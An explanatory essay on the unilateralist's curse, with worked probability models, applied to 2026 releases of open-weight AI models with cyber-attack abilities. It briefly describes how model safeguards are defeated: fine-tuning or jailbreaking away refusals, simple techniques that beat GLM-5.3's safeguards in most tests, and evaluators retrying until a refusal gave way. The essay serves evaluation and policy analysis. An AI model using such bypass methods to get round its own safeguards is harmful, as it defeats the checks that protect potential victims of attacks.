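# The unilateralist's curse and single decision points for releasing dangerous AI

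## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any member can take them alone. It arises even if every member wants only what is best for everyone. Each member judges the step separately and with some error, and the one with the most favourable judgment decides for the whole group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the effect in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* and gave a simple mathematical model of it. Their examples come from geoengineering, biotechnology, nuclear physics and journalism. Releases of artificial intelligence models raise the same problem, since several companies can now build models of similar ability and any one of them can permanently release its model to the public.

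### A release in August 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on software flaws without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that their company did not open the model to everyone because it expected the ability to spread to other developers' models and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. Those defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

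The Chinese developer Z.ai came to a different conclusion. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and within weeks published it for anyone to download. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns vulnerabilities into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, well behind Mythos 5 at 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the best unpublished models from six to seven months earlier.

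Z.ai had considered the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed the public release by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. Z.ai said the release would help defenders. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that openly published models with such hacking skills would probably worsen the threat.

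Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the 753 billion numbers that the model acquired in training and that determine how it behaves. A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes these numbers for anyone to download, run and modify. Under *hosted access*, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The host can monitor use, restrict it or withdraw the model. For example, Anthropic screens queries to its hosted models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut down accounts, according to an October MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). SecureWorld's *Alert* contrasted this with GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which also has open weights, so anyone who downloads it can run it without going through a vendor or leaving a record of use.

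*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added three kinds to GLM-5.3: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run alongside a model on its developer's servers, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can get past them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the refusal does not trigger). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, names both methods and adds that nobody can recall the weights after release. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

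Whether publication did more harm than good is still disputed. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, but added that defenders could benefit from the same capabilities. The model-sharing company Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models declined to help. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safe open models as public goods, but acknowledges that the risks of misuse are real and that release is irreversible. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in October after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, Lambert (2026) thought the risks had started to materialise, but cautioned that thefts from cryptocurrency firms were weak evidence of new harm because those firms have a long history of hacks. A developer that must decide before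 any of this evidence exists can only estimate the effects of release, and its knowledge of even its own model is imperfect. Z.ai wrote on the model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model's cyber capability had developed faster than the company expected.

### The formal model

Bostrom and colleagues define a *unilateralist situation* as one in which each member of a group can undertake an initiative, or block it, whatever the others think. Suppose that five developers hold similar models and four of them judge that publishing the weights would be too risky. The fifth developer alone then decides whether the weights are published, because the other four cannot stop it by refusing to publish.

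The formal model of this situation has N deciders. The initiative has a *true value*, V*, which is its net effect on the common good. V* may be positive or negative, and it is the same whoever acts. No decider knows V*, so each forms an estimate, V* + d, where d is a random error. The errors are independent and share a cumulative distribution function F, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x. Each decider acts if and only if their estimate is above zero.

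The formal model requires only that the deciders aim at the same thing, so it depends on very little moral theory. The 2013 working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) takes the common good to depend partly on everyone's wellbeing, but leaves open how individual wellbeing counts towards it, whether its distribution matters, and whether other things also have value.

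Now suppose that the initiative is harmful, so that V* is below zero. A decider goes wrong if V* + d is greater than zero, which is to say if the error d is greater than −V*. When V* is −1, for instance, the decider has to overrate the initiative by more than 1. The chance that a given decider does not make so large an error, and rightly holds back, is F(−V*). Since the errors are independent, the chance that all N deciders hold back is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case somebody acts. The chance P that at least one decider wrongly undertakes the initiative is therefore

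P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A true value of −1 then means that the initiative's harm equals one standard deviation of a decider's error. F(1) is 0.841, so a single decider holds back 84.1% of the time and wrongly goes ahead 15.9% of the time. With five deciders, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.841⁵, or 42.2%, so the harmful initiative goes ahead 57.8% of the time. The table gives P for several group sizes and three degrees of harm.

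| Deciders (N) | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that for V* = −1, the probability of a mistake passes 50% with just four agents. The exact figure for four is 49.9%, so it takes five to make the mistake more likely than not, but this small correction doesn't affect their point. Each of the five is as careful as a lone decider, who errs about one time in six. Over ten separate decisions of this kind, a group of five would take 5.8 harmful steps on average, compared with 1.6 for a lone decider.

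Adding deciders raises P, and with enough of them P comes as close to 1 as one likes. The proof in the working paper is that F(−V*) is below 1, so it shrinks towards zero when multiplied by itself often enough. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative is worse than that limit. No decider can then make a big enough mistake, and P is zero for a group of any size. Normal errors have no such limit, but the right-hand column of the table shows a similar, milder effect, in that well-meaning deciders seldom mistake a very harmful step for a good one. The curse mainly affects steps that are moderately bad and hard to assess.

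If errors are normally distributed, P depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of the errors, so how hard an initiative is to assess matters as much as how harmful it is. If better testing halved the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.5, an initiative with a true value of −1 would behave like one with a true value of −2 in the table, and the chance that at least one of five deciders wrongly went ahead would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%.

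A group in which anyone may act almost never misses a good initiative. If V* is +1, nothing happens only when every decider wrongly holds back. A lone decider makes that mistake 15.9% of the time, while five deciders all make it together about once in 10,000 cases. This advantage does not make up for the losses on harmful initiatives. Suppose good initiatives worth +1 and bad ones worth −1 are equally common. Moving from one decider to five nearly eliminates the 15.9% risk of missing a good initiative, but raises the risk of carrying out a bad one by 41.9 percentage points. The average result per decision falls from 0.34 to 0.21.

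### Good intentions and unbiased estimates

The curse can arise even when all the deciders want to act if and only if the initiative serves the common good, because they may still disagree about whether it does. Real deciders may also have interests of their own, and a company that releases a model usually hopes to gain by it. The working paper treats self-interest as an additional problem. A self-interested actor can do harm because the step is good for the actor and bad for others, or because the actor overrates the private benefit.

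The curse can arise even when each decider's estimates are unbiased. In the formal model, errors are symmetric, so each decider is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. The group is still biased toward acting, because a single decider who overrates the initiative can start it even if others underrate it.

If deciders lean towards optimism, even a lone decider will take too many harmful steps, which is a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism offers some protection, but this weakens as the group grows. Suppose that each decider underrates every initiative by half a standard deviation on average. For V* = −1, a lone decider wrongly goes ahead 6.7% of the time, and at least one of five does so 29.2% of the time. With ten deciders the figure is 49.9%, the same as for four unbiased ones.

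The curse arises only when deciders take their own estimates at face value and act as soon as those estimates are positive. An actor who knows that others face the same choice can allow for that. People in informal discussions tend to overlook this condition and treat the curse as affecting any group of agents who can act alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, was written to correct this misreading.

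### Auctions and juries

The same pattern occurs in auctions, where economists call it the *winner's curse*. Several people privately estimate what an item is worth, and the person with the highest estimate wins. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, the highest one tends to be too high, so the winner tends to pay more than the item is worth. If an item is worth 100 and five bidders' errors have a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 112 on average. With ten bidders, it will be about 115.

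A bidder, though, wants to gain from the purchase and bears the loss if it goes wrong, whereas the decider in a unilateralist situation is trying to benefit everyone, and everyone shares the consequences of a mistake. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, used the example of spraying sulphate aerosols into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which is cheap enough for any country to attempt. If each country judged the method separately, the one with the lowest estimate of the drawbacks and the highest estimate of the benefits would start. Armstrong added that most cities could probably afford it too, and that with so many possible actors, somebody will almost certainly begin, even if most of the world thinks the idea is terrible.

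The curse is compatible with a well-known argument for trusting groups, the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem's usual form, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters err independently. Bostrom and colleagues put the idea in terms of average estimates, which tend to get closer to the truth as the group grows. The curse arises because the highest estimate drifts further above the truth as the group grows.

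If five deciders each estimate the value of an initiative worth −1, the average of their estimates will be above zero in only about 1.3% of cases. The highest estimate will be above zero in 57.8% of cases, because it overrates the initiative by 1.16 on average. With ten deciders, that average overestimate rises to 1.54. The deciders' information and errors are the same whether the group acts on the average or the highest estimate, so the difference in outcomes comes from the decision rule. As a group grows, it becomes less likely to undertake a harmful initiative if it acts on its average estimate, but more likely if any member can act alone.

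### When one actor can block

The curse also has a reverse form, in which an initiative succeeds only if everyone takes part or consents, so any one actor can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if every object, living or dead, would weep for him. All did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Similarly, one signatory can block a treaty that every signatory must ratify, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgment that the resolution would do harm, as when the United States defended its veto of a 2011 resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the text would impede peace talks.

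The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good initiative. If the initiative has a true value of +1 and any of five deciders can block it, each wrongly does so with a probability of 15.9%, and at least one does so with a probability of 57.8%. The outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so an actor with the power to block should raise its estimate of the benefits, as Armstrong notes. If every developer or every government had to agree before an AI model could be released, the curse would therefore remain, but it would stop too many good releases instead of permitting too many bad ones as it does now.

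### Steps that nobody can reverse

Bostrom and colleagues say explicitly that the curse also affects actions that people can undo, though in a milder form, and the formal model does not require the initiative to be permanent. Somebody has to spend resources on undoing the mistake, damage may occur before anyone notices the mistake, and actors who disagree may keep undoing one another's work. A developer that wrongly offers a dangerous model through hosted access can shut the service down, which limits the harm to what happened in the meantime.

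When a step is irreversible, all the harm from a mistake remains. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and no one could undo the introduction.

Because publishing weights is irreversible, the risk of a mistaken release also grows over time. A developer that withholds its weights can reconsider later, and each reconsideration is another chance to err. If five deciders each judged a harmful release twice, with independent errors each time, the chance that at least one would release would rise from 58% to 82%, the same as for ten deciders judging once. In practice, a decider's second judgment will resemble its first, so the increase would be smaller.

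Armstrong agreed that the argument was true and "easy to follow", and asked where it matters in practice. He pointed out that in many fields, later checks catch early over-optimism. A researcher who uses software to find a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if the software warns of side effects, because the drug still faces many stages of testing designed to find them. The curse matters most where no such checks exist. Armstrong singled out small risks of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies, and thought future artificial intelligence would belong to all three.

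### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity* to counter the curse. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less willing to act or block alone, by just enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The principle still allows people to act, because a group that never acted would lose the good initiatives along with the bad.

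The paper describes three routes to this result. In *collective deliberation*, the actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. An actor who cannot consult the others can instead adjust its own estimate by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it less favourably. A sensible bidder at an auction does the same when she bids below her first estimate. In *moral deference*, whose slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought," actors keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, or to a person or institution with authority over it.

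The case for the principle holds only if people already act unilaterally too often. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group already has a strong bias against acting alone, following the principle would make that bias worse. They also concede that some past unilateral acts look beneficial in hindsight.

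## Do releases of AI models fit the theory?

Releases of AI models partly fit the theory of the unilateralist's curse, because any developer can publish its own weights whatever other developers think, and nobody can undo the publication. Releases depart from the theory because developers share some of their errors, have commercial and national motives, and build models that differ in ability and safeguards. A rival may also publish a similar model soon afterwards, in which case the first release only changes when such a model becomes available. Most of these departures make the curse weaker than in the formal model, although self-interest leads to additional harmful releases.

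### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, at first only through hosted access. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which is work on the visible part of websites and apps. Moonshot said at the launch that it would publish the weights on 27 July, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) page showed a countdown.

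In the meantime, two government bodies tested the model, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. One test was ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks each start from a recent vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. The most serious stage of an attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. K3 reached this stage on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average.

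The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

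K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An ordinary attacker in July could therefore choose between stronger models that would often refuse and K3, which was weaker but would usually try.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It made this decision alone. Other companies kept the weights of models with greater hacking ability private, but this could not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's. The release is therefore an example of one developer deciding for everyone. This does not show that the release was harmful, because the evaluation measured what K3 could do in tests, not what attackers and defenders did with it afterwards.

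### Can a developer take a release back?

Until 27 July, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 by shutting down its service. Publication ended that option. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it also ended any chance to strengthen the safeguards as people found weaknesses in them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but a few are enough to run it. A government that watched every large data centre could still miss people running copies elsewhere.

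Hosted access can also spread a capability permanently, though more slowly and less completely than publishing the weights. Developers can train a model on the outputs of another, a technique known as distillation. If a company shuts down a hosted model, it does not get back the outputs that other developers have already collected. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that large-scale distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.

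Published weights may also become less dangerous over time. A model that finds software flaws is less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. A mistaken release is permanent, but how long its harm lasts depends on how quickly defenders can respond.

### Does wide access help attackers or defenders?

Well-informed people disagree even about whether the true value of publishing a capable model's weights is positive or negative.

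*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open models, is hosted on Microsoft's website and dated 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights. More than 200 organisations signed it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Anthropic did not. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that open models can still make the world safer. They reasoned that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks, and that open models let many separate teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They added that intruders can breach closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

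Amodei's statement was a reply to this letter. He agreed with much of it, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own systems, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. But he did not accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. His main example was biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver even in the best case.

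Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of example. The signatories' argument about defenders concerned software, where one team can write a fix and send it to every user. A vaccine, by contrast, has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. A release could therefore improve cybersecurity but harm biosecurity, and its true value would be the sum of the two effects.

Even within cybersecurity, people disagree about whether open release helps attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. It also quoted Papadatos, a critic of open release, who called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. An experiment in October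 gave some support to this worry about speed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could, for about $1,000, build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Some participants seem to have changed their emphasis within months. OpenAI signed the letter in July, and its president warned about openly published hacking models less than four weeks later. Interconnects AI, the newsletter in which Lambert asked in October whether he had been wrong about the risks, also signed. Such changes suggest that people's estimates contain large errors, and the curse does the most damage when errors are large.

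Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can narrow the range of error, but evaluations like the one of K3 measure only how well a model attacks. The true value of a release also depends on how many defenders adopt the model, how quickly they fix the flaws it finds, and how many attackers would otherwise have gone without it. Two developers could therefore accept all of K3's evaluation results and still disagree about whether to release the model.

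### Do developers make the same mistakes?

In the formal model, each decider's error is independent of the others', but developers' errors probably aren't, because developers rely on much of the same evidence. For instance, Z.ai used ExploitBench to describe GLM-5.3, and AISI and CAISI used it to assess K3. If ExploitBench overstates how useful a model would be to real attackers, everyone who relies on it will tend to overestimate the danger.

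Open models seem to lag closed ones by less on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public data, but eight to ten months behind on the eight with private data. Developers who looked only at the public results would all make the same mistake of overrating open models. Commercial pressure can also shift developers' judgements in the same direction, since one company's successful launch may lead several rivals to view releasing their own models more favourably.

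Correlated errors make the curse weaker. Suppose that half the variance of each decider's error comes from a source that all the deciders share, and half from a source of their own. The correlation between any two deciders' errors is then 0.5. The error can be written as

d = (C + S) / √2

where C is the shared part, S is the decider's own part, and both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviation of the whole error at 1, so a lone decider is exactly as reliable as before.

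If a harmful initiative has a true value of −1, a decider rightly holds back when d is less than 1, which means S is less than √2 − C. For any given C, the chance that all five deciders hold back is F(√2 − C)⁵, because their own errors are still independent. This chance is 66% if C is zero. It falls to 13% if C is +1, where the shared evidence makes the initiative look better than it is, and rises to 96% if C is −1. Averaging over all possible values of C gives 58.6%, so the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead is 41.4%, compared with 57.8% when the errors are independent. The table gives the results for other correlations and for ten deciders.

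| Correlation between errors | Five deciders | Ten deciders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| 0.9 | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

With a correlation of 0.5, five deciders go wrong about as often as three independent ones would. If the correlation were perfect, all five would always make the same choice and the curse would disappear, leaving only the 15.9% risk of a lone decider. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since developers do not publish the estimates needed to calculate the real correlation. The split between Amodei and the signatories of the letter suggests that the real correlation is well below 1.

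Pooling judgments also helps less when deciders share errors. If five deciders with independent errors acted on their average estimate, they would undertake this harmful initiative 1.3% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would do so 9.8% of the time, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. Following the average instead of letting any one decider act alone would prevent 57 harmful releases in every 100 decisions if the errors were independent, and 32 if they had a correlation of 0.5.

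### Commercial and national motives

Bostrom and colleagues assume that every decider acts for the common good. Moonshot gave reasons for publishing K3 that appeal to the common good. *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3* (李宇彤, Li Yutong, 2026) reports that the company believes open weights make advanced AI easier to obtain, encourage innovation and give users more control over their data. Moonshot also described an open and diverse ecosystem as the best place for general AI to develop.

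The company also had money at stake. According to the same article, an unnamed source said that Moonshot planned to open talks in August on its last funding round before a stock-market listing, and hoped for a valuation of $50 billion. K3 reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models within half an hour of its release, which is valuable publicity for a company looking for investors. But publishing the weights also let customers use K3 without paying Moonshot for access, and the cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks were ready to run it on the first day. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the company's commercial interest favored releasing the weights, or how much that interest mattered.

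To add self-interest to the formal model, suppose that a release would harm the world by 1 and that each developer counts its own expected gain as a benefit of 0.5. A developer then publishes if it overrates the release by more than 0.5, rather than by more than 1. A lone developer wrongly publishes 30.9% of the time instead of 15.9%, and at least one of five does so 84.2% of the time instead of 57.8%. The curse cannot explain the lone developer's increase, because it needs a group. The usual remedies for the curse would not remove the effect of self-interest either. If the five developers acted on the average of their estimates while still counting their own gains, they would publish 13.2% of the time, ten times as often as if they cared only about the common good.

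Companies can also have commercial reasons to keep weights private. A company that sells hosted access loses customers when a rival gives away a comparable model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open weights unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Amodei denied that protecting Anthropic from competition had ever been his goal. Whoever is right, some of the companies that held back while Moonshot published may have seen little danger in open weights and preferred to sell access, so keeping weights private does not show that a company judged publication harmful.

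National motives are a further difficulty for the theory, because they can give the deciders different goals. The signatories of the July letter counted American technological leadership among the benefits of open models, but Moonshot has no reason to value that. Amodei worried most that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression, and he thought open weights were irrelevant to this danger. If two developers disagree because one gives more weight to its own country's advantage, more evidence about the model will not bring their estimates together. The curse describes mistakes by deciders who share a goal, so it does not explain that part of the disagreement.

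### Differences between one release and another

In the formal model, an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. In practice, the harm an AI model does depends on its abilities, its safeguards and the terms on which people can use it, which all vary between developers. Moonshot published K3 on the date it had announced, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Even so, Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran these tests and competes with Z.ai, but AISI got similar results with other open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's evaluators got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

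A cheaper model also lets an attacker make more attempts on the same budget. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The assumption of equal value therefore fails when one developer is considering open weights and another is considering hosted access. It holds better when both are considering open weights for models with similar abilities. Users can strip the safeguards from either model, so differences in how carefully the developers prepared their models matter less after release.

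The comparison also depends on how similar the models are. The leading American models could take over a browser in about half of the ExploitBench tasks and K3 in none, so publishing the weights of one of those models would have been a much larger step than publishing K3's. Suppose one of five developers could publish a model with a true value of −1, while the other four have more dangerous models with a true value of −2. The chance that at least one of them wrongly publishes is 23.3%, well below the 57.8% for five models with a value of −1 each, because the four developers seldom mistake such a harmful release for a good one. Applying the theory means counting the developers that have a model of roughly the same ability and might seriously consider publishing it. In the summer of 2026, there were far fewer of these than companies building large models.

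### Would somebody else have released it anyway?

A release matters less if people could soon have got the same abilities elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. They found that there was not enough research at the time to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse. The models they had in mind were far weaker than K3, but the method still applies.

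Several closed models were better at hacking than K3, but they came with safeguards and monitoring, so K3 mainly gave attackers the freedom to use a less capable model unobserved. The weights of the next open model, GLM-5.3, came out about a month after K3's. CAISI's September assessment, which Fasano and colleagues cite, rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If Moonshot had kept K3's weights private and Z.ai had still released GLM-5.3, attackers would have had to wait only about a month for a stronger open model.

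Estimates of how far open models trail the closed frontier provide more general evidence. The newest is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December. It measures how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

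Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI estimated in July that the best of them trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's later figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's July range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as Mythos 5, which dates from June.

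These figures measure how soon open models match closed ones, not how soon a second open model would replace the first. That replacement can come much sooner, as it did for K3, or much later if only one developer near the frontier is willing to publish. The measured lag also depends partly on earlier decisions to publish. It would have been longer if Moonshot and Z.ai had both kept their weights private in the summer of 2026.

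The main weakness of the argument that somebody else would have released the model anyway is that several developers can rely on it at once. Each may correctly believe that another will publish if it does not, and so see its own release as harmless. If all of them reason this way, the group publishes a model that it could have kept private by acting together. One release can also encourage the next. According to Li, after K3 appeared, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would train a two-trillion-parameter model with the explicit aim of beating it. That announcement concerned training, not the publication of weights, but it suggests that developers react to one another, so later releases might not have happened on the same dates without the earlier ones.

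If another developer really will release an equivalent model soon, the curse only makes the harm start earlier. Suppose a release would do harm worth 1 over a year, but the equivalent model will come out after a month. The first release then causes only a twelfth of the harm. If developers' errors in estimating the harm shrink in the same proportion, the chance that at least one of five wrongly publishes is still 57.8%, but the expected loss per decision falls from 0.58 to about 0.05.

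Even a short delay can help. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that, with the most advanced systems, a lead of about six months would give developers time to warn of a coming danger and plan for it, if they learn to control their closed models. The value of an extra month depends on whether defenders use it. Companies may prevent a good deal of harm if they spend the month repairing thousands of vulnerabilities, but a month would do little against a biological weapon if the defence takes years.

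The theory therefore applies best when a developer openly releases a model with an ability that no other open model has and that no other developer is about to publish. K3 only partly met the first condition, since it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the most serious kind of browser attack. GLM-5.3 soon overtook it. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits better because, according to AISI, it was the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5 on the new simulated networks.

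## Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who acted against the opinion of nearly everyone around them. If those people had followed the principle of conformity and held back because others did, the world might have lost more than it gained. This is the most serious objection to trying to remove the curse at all, and "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", the paper that proposed the principle, raises it.

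Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear whether following the principle in the past would have made things better overall. They accept that mavericks and dissidents often brought about important advances that their contemporaries disliked and institutions tried to suppress. Their main example in the 2013 working paper was Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they called "embarrassing" for their argument. They dropped Galileo from the 2016 version but kept Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

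Hornbein (2020) built on this concession in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong. He added four more people who did good by acting alone: Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false; Oskar Schindler, who saved about 1,200 Jews from the Holocaust; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands; and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Hornbein argued that many things already discourage people from acting alone, including the urge to agree with a group, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. He thought a general principle of conformity would add another. He accepted that weapons technology calls for special caution, but thought people already understood its dangers and that well-meaning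 individuals acting alone contributed little to them. In his view, anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

It is less clear whether other unilateral acts did more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and a huge explosion. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew. Its staff thought that challenging nuclear secrecy was worth the risk of helping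 other countries build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether either disclosure was a mistake.

### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Ellsberg began copying the 7,000-page history now known as the Pentagon Papers in October 1969. Most colleagues with clearance to read it presumably thought that leaking it would not serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues therefore accept that if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have had to keep the papers secret.

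Ellsberg did consult other people. In *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from his memoirs, he describes trying to persuade senators to release the study. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked whether it was not "only history". George McGovern, who was running for president, promised to read the papers into the Senate record but changed his mind a week later. Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, then asked why he was so sure the senators were wrong. He replied that he could not be sure, but he was the only one who had read the documents, so he had to rely on his own judgment.

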